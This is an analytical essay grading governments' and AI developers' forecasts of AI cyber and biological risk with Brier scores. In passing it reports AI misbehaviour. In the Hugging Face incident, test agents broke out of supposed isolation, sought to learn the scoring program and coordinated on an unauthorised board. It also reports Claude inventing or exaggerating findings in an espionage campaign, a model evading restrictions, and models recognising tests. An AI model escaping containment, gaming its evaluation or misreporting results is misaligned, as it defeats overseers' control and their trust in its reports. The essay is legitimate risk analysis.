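In October 2023 the UK Government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". A hacking campaign in September 2025 came closest to contradicting this. Anthropic reported that November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions in each operation. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to full automation.

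The government's judgement held, even if "by 2025" includes all of that year, but someone who thinks 90% is close enough to "fully" would score the judgement as wrong. The evidence also comes from a company describing the misuse of its own product, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs.

The NCSC similarly judged in May 2025 that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027." By the spring of 2026 this forecast looked much less likely to hold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, the tests showed that work that took skilled people days now takes hours. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports AISI's finding that the best models could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable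 networks by themselves. These findings came from tests, which do not show that anyone had attacked a real organisation this way.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of AI agents that it believed were isolated when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

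This incident can be scored in two ways against the NCSC's forecast. The first coding counts the forecast event as having happened, because the agents attacked a real company from start to finish without a human attacker directing them, and the NCSC forecast the development of such attacks without specifying who must carry them out. The rival coding counts it as not having happened, because the NCSC was writing about hostile states and criminals, while these agents belonged to a developer that had given them a hacking task and the tools for it. It is also unclear whether the attack was "advanced", since the assessment does not define the term. The rival score is provisional until the deadline passes.

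The NCSC was less careful in its next sentence, which said without any probability word that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". If a scorer read that as certainty and counted the July breach, the penalty would be 1, the worst possible. The "unlikely" in the preceding sentence, read as about 30%, would receive a much smaller penalty.

The forecast may have proved inaccurate partly because the trend was steeper than it had looked. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024, and two newer models then exceeded both trends. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about thirty-fourfold at the faster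 one. A two-year forecast based on the slower trend could easily be wrong even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

### Other forecasts about technology and attackers

In October 2023 the government judged it "highly unlikely" that open-source models would overtake the best commercial ones by 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close with its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o1 on two mathematics tests but lower on tests of science and general knowledge. The strongest models at the end of both 2024 and 2025 were closed, so the judgement held whether "by 2025" meant the start or the end of that year.

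The government also judged a slowdown in the pace of development "unlikely". AISI's finding that the doubling rate has increased supports this judgement, at least for cyber tasks. "Pace" could be measured in several other ways, but no common measure of AI ability suggests a slowdown before the end of 2025.

The government said generative AI would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers do things they previously could not. Three months later, the NCSC said sophisticated uses of AI were "highly likely" to remain restricted to attackers with good training data, considerable expertise and resources. Both judgements can be true if novices gain only basic abilities.

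The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's records of misuse. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes findings consistent with AI letting low-skilled attackers operate at the technical level of far more capable ones. These findings support the government's judgement and count against the NCSC's. The firm cautions that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, which the most capable attackers may deliberately avoid.

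The first coding counts both judgements as correct, because novices gained new abilities and the best-documented sophisticated campaign came from a state-backed group that surely had skill and money. But that group, GTG-1002, used a commercial model that anyone could pay for, which makes the NCSC's emphasis on training data look mistaken. A scorer who thinks the low-skilled attackers in Anthropic's records had reached sophisticated uses by January 2026 would count the NCSC's judgement as a failure. If scorers apply the earliest deadline to the government's judgement, they would find little evidence that novices had gained much before 2025.

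The NCSC also thought that "more advanced uses" of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely" before 2025. There is no well-known case of an attacker using AI in this way by then. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent had found an exploitable flaw in widely used database software, but Google was looking for flaws to fix. The outcome is disputable because the NCSC did not define "more advanced", and states conceal their best methods. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence, so it is probably the only body that could properly judge whether its forecast was right.

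In May 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would "highly likely" improve skilled attackers' ability to find and exploit zero-days, which are software flaws with no available fix. Expert Insights reports that Google has since disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI. This event matches the forecast well, but the NCSC limited its judgement to attackers able to adapt or build their own models, so a strict scorer would want to know whether these attackers could.

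### The 2024 elections

In the 2023 document the government warned that risks to political systems would grow by 2025, "becoming as significant as digital risks". It said bots, fake videos and personalised disinformation might undermine trust in government and deepen polarisation. In its annual review that November, the NCSC judged that language models would "almost certainly" be used to fabricate content in the coming general election.

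The NCSC's election forecast came true, but a single fabricated post would have been enough to fulfil it. The government's forecast made a much bolder claim about the size of a risk, and studies of the 2024 elections do not support it. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Sam Stockwell, Alan Turing Institute, 2024) found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British campaign and 11 during the European Parliament and French campaigns, and no evidence that they changed the results.

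Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. The deceptive ones would generally have been cheap to make without AI. After the year's major elections, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated on elections, politics and social topics, though Meta has an interest in that figure being low.

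None of these studies measured whether voters had come to trust genuine material less, which was part of the government's concern. A risk can also be serious in a year when little harm occurs. But the government compared political risks with digital ones, and by the end of 2025 criminals and spies had used AI against many organisations, while political harm on a similar scale is hard to find.

The government wrote that these risks "will" grow and become as significant, without using a term from the probability yardstick. A scorer must therefore either leave the forecast out or treat "will" as "almost certain". The main score leaves it out, and a second calculation includes it to show how much the score changes.

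### The scores

The judgements, with the yardstick range for each and the midpoint in brackets, are:

| Judgement | Document | Probability | Deadline | Outcome and main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source models "highly unlikely to be more capable than leading commercial frontier models by 2025" | October 2023 | 10–20% (0.15) | End of 2024 or 2025 | Did not happen; closed models led at both dates |
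| Generative AI "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" | October 2023 | 25–35% (0.30) | End of 2024 or 2025 | Did not happen; people still made decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign |
| "Unlikely that the pace of technological development will slow" | October 2023 | 25–35% (0.30) | End of 2024 or 2025 | Did not happen; AISI measured faster progress |
| AI will "almost certainly enable less-sophisticated threat actors to conduct previously unattainable attacks" | October 2023 | 95–100% (0.975) | Taken as end of 2025 | Happened, on Anthropic's misuse data |
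| "More advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025" | January 2024 | 25–35% (0.30) | End of 2024 | Did not happen, on public evidence |
| Sophisticated uses "highly likely to be restricted" to well-equipped attackers | January 2024 | 80–90% (0.85) | January 2026 | Held; GTG-1002 was a state-backed group |
| AI will "highly likely enhance zero-day discovery and exploitation" | May 2025 | 80–90% (0.85) | End of 2026 or 2027 | Happened; Google disrupted a campaign |
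| "Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" are "unlikely to 2027" | May 2025 | 25–35% (0.30) | End of 2026 or 2027 | Happened, counting the Hugging Face breach |
| Political risks "becoming as significant as digital risks" | October 2023 | No yardstick word | End of 2024 or 2025 | Did not happen, on studies of the 2024 elections |

An event given 0.30 scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it does not. The full set of Brier scores is:

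| Event or condition forecast | Brier score, first coding | Brier score, rival coding |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models overtake | 0.0225 | not disputed |
| Hacking fully automated by 2025 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Development slows | 0.09 | not disputed |
| Novices gain new attacks | 0.0006 | 0.9506 |
| More advanced uses before 2025 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Sophisticated uses stay restricted | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
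| AI improves zero-day attacks | 0.0225 | not disputed |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| **Mean of the eight** | **0.10** | |
| Political risks match digital ones (left out of the mean) | 0.95 if "will" means "almost certain" | |

The mean penalty of 0.10 is well below the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The forecast about fully automated attacks accounts for about 59% of the total penalty. If the Hugging Face breach does not count and no other attack settles that forecast before the deadline, the mean falls to 0.05.

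The two rival codings cannot both apply, because they assume different deadlines. A scorer can count GTG-1002 as full automation "by 2025" only if the deadline is the end of 2025, while the objection to the novices forecast depends on a deadline at the start of that year. The worst case is therefore the highest mean that uses one deadline consistently, rather than the sum of the higher scores in both columns. That mean is 0.36, with the earlier date, which is clearly worse than forecasting 50% every time.

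The mean score depends much less on how the yardstick words are read than on how the outcomes are coded. Under the first coding, the mean is 0.08 using the end of each word's range that most favours the forecasters, and 0.13 using the other end. Changing how the outcomes are coded moves the mean from 0.05 to 0.36. A government that wants its AI forecasts scored would gain more from defining the events it forecasts than from replacing words with numbers.

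The mean also depends on which judgements a scorer includes. The NCSC gave a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. Universal access to anything within two years is barely conceivable, so this forecast will almost inevitably score 0.0006, and including it would improve the mean. The body of the May 2025 assessment uses "almost certain" or "almost certainly" more than a dozen times, often about things already under way, and "unlikely" only once. Scoring every judgement would therefore probably produce an excellent mean that is weak evidence of skill.

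### Which way the errors run

To see whether the documents overstated danger, a scorer has to express each forecast as the probability of the more dangerous outcome. For instance, a 30% chance that progress slows becomes a 70% chance that it does not. Expressed this way, the eight forecasts average 47%. Under the first coding, four of the eight dangerous outcomes (50%) happened, so the documents understated the danger by about three percentage points.

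Adding the political forecast, a single sentence with no yardstick word, makes the British government look slightly alarmist instead of slightly complacent. If "will" is read as 97.5%, the average forecast rises to 52% and the share of forecasts that came true falls to 44%, an overstatement of about eight points. The mean Brier score roughly doubles, to 0.20.

The rival codings widen the range of results in both directions. If a scorer settles every disputed cyber outcome as the more dangerous one, seven of the eight happened and the documents understated the danger by 41 percentage points; if every dispute is settled as the less dangerous one, two happened and the documents overstated it by 22. The eight judgements are also not independent, since several depend on how quickly AI learned to hack.

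The individual errors are more informative than the average. The government expected AI to disrupt politics more than it visibly did. If the July breach counts, the NCSC expected people to remain necessary in advanced attacks for longer than they did. Making all the forecasts more alarming, or all of them less alarming, would have corrected one of these errors and worsened the other.

The missed forecast about automation is also weak evidence of complacency. The documents called four of the eight events "unlikely", and one of the four happened. That rate, 25%, is within the yardstick's range for the word. If each event independently had a 30% chance, the probability of at least one happening was about 76%. Readers who took "unlikely" to mean that they could ignore the possibility misread the forecast, and their error was larger than the NCSC's.

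### Judgements that no one can score

The NCSC's leading judgement of January 2024, on the volume and impact of cyber attacks, is loosely worded and has no baseline. The obvious source for one is the NCSC's count of "nationally significant" incidents, which was 89 in the year to August 2024. CyberSmart's *6 key takeaways from the NCSC Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives 204 for the following year, and ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* gives 80 for the year to August 2026.

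These figures are consistent with the forecast coming true and the trend then reversing, but the fall to 80 could reflect either fewer serious attacks or a change in how the NCSC classified them, and the totals do not show which. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reports that Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, described the number of incidents as "fairly steady" in a speech at the agency's conference in Glasgow, midway through the year in which the count fell. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes him as saying that the NCSC had handled over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. That is a different category, and many of those incidents were presumably not nationally significant.

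Even a clear rise in attacks would not show that AI caused it. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations "will indicate" that attackers had made effective use of AI. This test is circular because it assumes that AI contributed to the increase, which is what it was supposed to establish. Recorded attacks can also increase because of a war, a rise in ransom payments or better reporting.

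The 2024 assessment includes a table that rates how much AI would help three types of attacker, from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift". The forecast for highly capable states was minimal uplift in lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others. By Anthropic's account, Claude did much of that work for GTG-1002, so this rating was probably too low, but nobody can calculate by how much because the scale has no units.

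The assumption of no breakthrough in "transformative AI" is also hard to check. The assessment's glossary defines the term as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, so readers must decide for themselves whether one has arrived. The 2025 assessment drops this assumption and warns that technical surprise is "likely". In 2023 the government judged that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge. Warning of unspecified surprises is sensible, but any surprise would confirm such a warning.

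Other documents give no probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote with the backing of about thirty governments, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. These paths cover nearly everything that could happen, and without a probability for each, no outcome could count against the report. The British government's AI scenarios for 2030 similarly set out five possible worlds. Such scenarios can help officials plan for several futures, but they don't forecast which one will happen.

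### What the NCSC revised in 2026

The NCSC has updated its forecasts but does not appear to have publicly graded the old ones. Its 2025 assessment "builds on" the 2024 one but does not say which earlier judgements held up. In November 2026 it published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028.

The NCSC should explain why its probability wording has changed. In 2024 it was "almost certain" that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the NCSC's annual review, describes AI as "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity. That is a fall from at least 95% to between 80% and 90%, while the evidence grew much stronger. The NCSC may have meant a different effect or chosen the phrase loosely. Its tone elsewhere has become more urgent, and it later titled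 a blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The most useful new judgement concerns critical infrastructure, such as power and water, because it gives an event, a date and a probability. *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware will hit British critical infrastructure by 2028. The judgement still needs a rule for what makes malware "AI-powered", and "by 2028" could mean by the start or the end of that year.

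Other accounts of the forecast change or omit its probability. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association, calls the same attack "likely". The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), gives no probability. If no such attack occurs, "highly likely" scores 0.72, "likely" scores 0.42 and an unqualified prediction scores 1. A scorer should use the assessment's wording, although most people will have read only the headline.

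Public accounts of the NCSC's May 2025 assessment also changed how certain its forecasts sounded. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, then a cabinet minister, presented the assessment as declassified intelligence showing that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of cyber attacks. The NCSC had written "almost certainly", so he removed a small amount of doubt. Tech Monitor added doubt to another forecast, writing that AI tools would "likely" help attackers exploit known flaws where the NCSC had again written "almost certainly".

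Later official statements partly support the government's 2023 judgement that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. Horne said in November 2026 that any coming surge in incidents would happen because attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at much greater scale, not because AI had invented new ways to attack. In an open letter to business leaders, the government recommended the same defences against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. A scorer cannot assign a Brier score to "more likely than", but the 2023 judgement seems to have been right for cyber attacks.

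### The American threat assessment and the British risk register

The US Annual Threat Assessment, in which the intelligence agencies list the main dangers to the country each year, offers much less to score. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, quotes three passages on AI from the 2026 edition and says the report contains nothing else on the technology's dangers. In these passages, the agencies call for humans to keep control of the machines, mention risks from AI autonomy and expect AI and quantum computing to have "a significant impact on national security". None of the passages gives a date or defines an event.

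Klippenstein, a journalist who is sceptical of warnings about extinction, takes this restraint as a sign that the agencies view AI realistically. He may be right, but the lack of forecasts does not mean that the agencies forecast a low risk. The passages also fall short of the agencies' own standards, under which analysts are supposed to address likelihood and timing. Klippenstein also quotes a Homeland Security assessment that a scorer could not mark right or wrong either. It describes AI as "adding layers of complexity to the threats we face" and identifies problems ranging from election interference to the spread of chemical and biological knowledge.

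Britain's risk register has strict time limits that keep many AI risks out. The public register summarises the classified National Security Risk Assessment and considers malicious acts over two years, and accidents and natural hazards over five. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the classified assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The assessment requires a likelihood estimate for each risk it includes, but it treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, not as an acute risk of its own.

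A two-year limit helps with scoring because officials may still be in their jobs when the results of their estimates are known. But it also means that they need not give a probability for an AI catastrophe in 2035, even if they think one quite likely. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should worry less about ranking such risks and instead ask which capabilities would help across many possible crises. They note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020, yet the country's preparations did not anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Their proposal might lead to better preparations, but it would not show whether officials can judge how likely an AI crisis is, because it does not require them to give probabilities.

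## AI developers' estimates of the risk from their own models

Government analysts judge AI mostly from the outside, while the companies that build the models can test them before anyone else sees them. These companies publish long documents about the results, but very little in them is in a form a scorer could use.

Developers make three kinds of statement about danger, and news reports often confuse them. A *dated forecast* is a prediction with a deadline, such as that AI will write most software within six months. A *threshold finding* is a claim that a model has or has not reached a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous skill that the developer has defined and at which stronger safeguards are due. A *precautionary rating* is a decision to treat a model as if it had reached the threshold when the developer does not know whether it has.

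Scorers can check a dated forecast once its date passes. For a finding about whether a model has crossed a threshold, waiting doesn't help, but other testers can repeat the tests and dispute the result. A precautionary rating is neither true nor false, just as buying fire insurance is not a prediction of fire, so scorers can judge only whether the benefits of the caution outweighed its drawbacks.

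### OpenAI's ratings in biology and hacking

OpenAI defines its thresholds, including High and Critical, in its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a launch, OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry. A model meets that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and was being cautious. It used almost the same sentence for its gpt-5-thinking model the next month.

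Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's High capability rating for ChatGPT Agent meant the agent "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, presenting a precaution as a finding. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on ailabwatch, a blog that follows developers' safety tests, interpreted the rating more carefully. It reported OpenAI's position that the agent might have High capability, and noted that OpenAI's case for safety therefore rested on safeguards for the first time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. That is a reasonable defence of the decision, but OpenAI had not published an estimate that anyone could check.

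The cyber ratings moved further. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that early tests of an unreleased model called Astra meant the company could not rule out Critical. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI believed Astra did meet it.

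| Date | Model and field | OpenAI's wording | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology | "treat this launch as High" | Precautionary rating |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking, biology | "treat gpt-5-thinking as High" | Precautionary rating |
| December 2025 | Future models, cyber | "as though each new model could reach" High | Precautionary planning |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, cyber | "cannot rule out" Critical | Precautionary rating |
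| 18 August 2026 | Astra, cyber | "may meet" Critical | Precautionary rating |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, cyber | "meets" Critical | Threshold finding |

None of these is a dated forecast. Press coverage was again uneven. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) kept the phrase "cannot rule out", while the headline of ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* described Astra as passing the threshold, although OpenAI had not yet concluded that.

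### Why "cannot rule out" has no probability

The phrase "cannot rule out" comes from how developers test their models. A model that fails a *rule-out* test probably lacks the dangerous ability, because the real task would be harder, but a model that passes may or may not have it. Developers therefore use the phrase when they no longer have evidence of safety, and it would be accurate whether the chance of Critical capability was 2% or 90%.

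No later result could contradict OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra on 7 August. The statement would still have been true if fuller tests had placed Astra below Critical. Scoring it as a 50% forecast would attribute to OpenAI an estimate it never made, and scoring it as the whole range from 1% to 99% would give a penalty anywhere from almost zero to 0.98.

Could one work backwards from the decision to a probability? Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost C, and that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards costs L. If the chance that the model is dangerous is p, the expected cost of doing nothing is pL and the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C. Acting is cheaper when

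p > C / (C + L)

If the harm would be 99 times as great as the burden of the safeguards, a company should act when the probability of harm exceeds 1%. If it would be four times as great, the threshold is 20%. Outsiders know neither the harm nor the burden, so they can infer from a precautionary rating only that the company's estimate exceeded some unknown threshold. A company with a 1% threshold should expect most of its precautionary ratings to prove unnecessary, so a long run of unnecessary ratings would not show that it exaggerates the risk.

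OpenAI could easily have made its statement scorable. If it had given a 70% chance on 7 August that it would rate Astra Critical by 1 September, its penalty would have been 0.09. OpenAI would have been forecasting its own verdict, which is a weakness, but an outside panel could have given the verdict instead.

Precaution also weakens the incentive to find out whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says this question is "less consequential" when the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, and that it may discuss it in less detail. That is a sensible use of staff time, but it means that many precautionary ratings will never be confirmed or refuted.

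### How good the evidence for "Critical" was

A model reaches Critical under OpenAI's policy if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so it assembled a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, and during this test it also discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

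This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, and much better evidence than a quiz about hacking. It is harder to tell whether the ability extends to "many" critical systems, since the examples OpenAI described are one browser, one operating system and V8. The finding may well be right, but the threshold doesn't specify a number, so the company decided how many systems were enough.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), Anthropic's threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that significantly help attackers, and now covers only those that can stand in for scarce human experts. The same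 model could therefore be rated "not crossed" under the new wording and "crossed" under the old one. Anyone who tracks these ratings over time has to keep a copy of each version of the rules.

The problem is common to the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". The scores are partly subjective and cover written policies, which may differ from practice. Still, a developer that has not stated what probability of disaster it would accept has little reason to estimate the actual probability.

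### A biological threat claim and a randomised trial

OpenAI's biology threshold depends on what a novice could do with a model's help, which can be tested on people. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet.

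In the trial, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result gives no sign that AI helped novices finish, and it counts against Fortune's reading of the High rating. It does not show that OpenAI was wrong, because OpenAI had said only that it lacked definitive evidence either way.

Nine successes are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had about a 70% chance of failing to detect it. In a secondary analysis that pooled the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74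 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (more than double the chance of success).

The trial cannot show how much models released in 2026 would help the same people. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions on which experts averaged 0.221, and it exceeded Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on two longer virology exercises. These results are a reason to run a new trial, but they can't replace one, since mid-2025 models also did well on biology tests and their users still mostly failed in the laboratory. Anthropic did not run a trial with people for Opus 5, reasoning that the model was no more capable than its strongest model, Mythos 5. No published trial appears to have repeated the laboratory experiment with a 2026 model.

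Even a large and recent trial would measure only one part of the risk. The probability of an attack also depends on how many people would attempt one, whether they could obtain materials, and whether the safeguards would stop them. Doubling a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10% adds far more risk than doubling it from one in a million to two in a million.

### Anthropic's rating rises from "very low" to "low"

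Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic labels the risk that remains after safeguards. In its July card for Opus 5, it rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) as "very low", the same label it used in February. It still considered the risk higher than before Claude Mythos Preview.

The August *Risk Report* raised the rating to "low" three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the cybersecurity incidents had increased the company's uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, keeps the rating at "low".

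Greater uncertainty can justify raising an estimate of a rare risk. Suppose a company is sure that the chance of disaster is 0.1%, then learns something that makes it only 90% confident in that figure, with a 10% chance that the true figure is 5%. Its overall estimate rises to 0.59%, almost six times as high, although it still thinks the old figure is probably correct. Anthropic may have reasoned similarly, but readers cannot tell from the two labels.

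In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes the danger as a model taking actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe", but nobody can observe a rise in odds. Even a catastrophe that investigators traced to Claude would not disprove either label, though it would count heavily against "very low" and somewhat less against "low".

A year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of whether the risk is "very low" or "low". If, for illustration, "very low" means 0.1% a year and "low" means 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0% under the first and 90.4% under the second. A safe decade would therefore favour "very low" by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 250 such years to favour it by a factor of ten, whereas Anthropic revised its rating after three weeks.

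The reasoning behind the labels is easier to test. Anthropic built its August assessment from separate claims, and claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic thinks each line of evidence makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so its overall conclusion is stronger than the one it draws from any single line.

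Combining the four lines of evidence this way is valid if they are independent. If each alone would reduce the probability from 50% to 25% (odds of 1 to 3), four independent lines would reduce it to about 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81). But if all four share a flaw, the probability may stay near 25%. Models' ability to recognise tests would be such a flaw, since it could mislead testers of both earlier and current models. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment. It found elevated signs of such awareness in Opus 5, but judged it unlikely that this had significantly undermined its conclusions.

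Outsiders have checked the argument to a limited extent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, relies solely on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A review like this can find a bad inference, but it is unlikely to find a fact that the company has missed.

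Anthropic's February report did not treat the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers as a source of risk. According to the Russian article, which draws on the August report, filters against help with biological weapons had been off on those platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations went through them. The internal setting that turned off the filters had also turned off logging. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, which flagged 1,197 of them. Anthropic found no clear malicious use, but concluded that other unknown problems were now more likely.

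This lapse shows that one of the facts behind the February rating was wrong, though it does not prove that the rating was too low, since no attack followed. Checking such facts is probably the most useful test of a residual-risk rating, because it can be done without waiting for a disaster. In the July card, Anthropic gave another figure that it could forecast and check: Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. Anthropic could publish a range for this figure before releasing its next model, then compare it with the result.

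Errors in earlier ratings often carry over to the ratings of new models. Anthropic rated Opus 5 largely by comparing it with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on most automated biology tests, and the judgement that it was weaker drew on a protein-design experiment. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another. Three runs are weak evidence for ranking two models, and even a reliable comparison would not help much if Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 too leniently.

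The finding on automated research has a different weakness. A model can reach Anthropic's threshold by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic used to rule this out with a set of automated tasks, but it no longer relies on them because Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two. It now relies most on its staff's experience that the model is not close to replacing them. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) complains that Anthropic is "going on vibes". That is a little harsh, because people who use a model every day know a lot about its limits. A model can also reach the threshold by dramatically speeding up AI progress, which Anthropic judges partly by whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in its pace. This test is quantitative, but the company publishes only some of the measurements, for competitive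 reasons.

### Dated claims by company leaders

Company leaders make bolder claims in interviews than their companies make in safety documents, and the interview claims are easier to score. However, they are personal views, not official estimates. Most are about AI's future capabilities rather than harm, though the speed of progress affects nearly every estimate of risk.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it "may" be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. The deadline for the first prediction was September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks predictions, marks it as missed.

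Amodei said that October that the claim had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which is narrower than the claim most listeners heard. His statement also fits poorly with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026. The two figures may measure different things, and "over 80%" could include 90%, but if Anthropic had already passed 90% by that October, it would probably have said so. The forecast seems to have been wrong for software in general and perhaps only months early for Anthropic.

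He gave no probability, so his score depends on how "I think" is read. The Brier penalty for being wrong is 0.56 if it means 75% and 0.90 if it means 95%. The second claim cannot be scored because it uses only "may".

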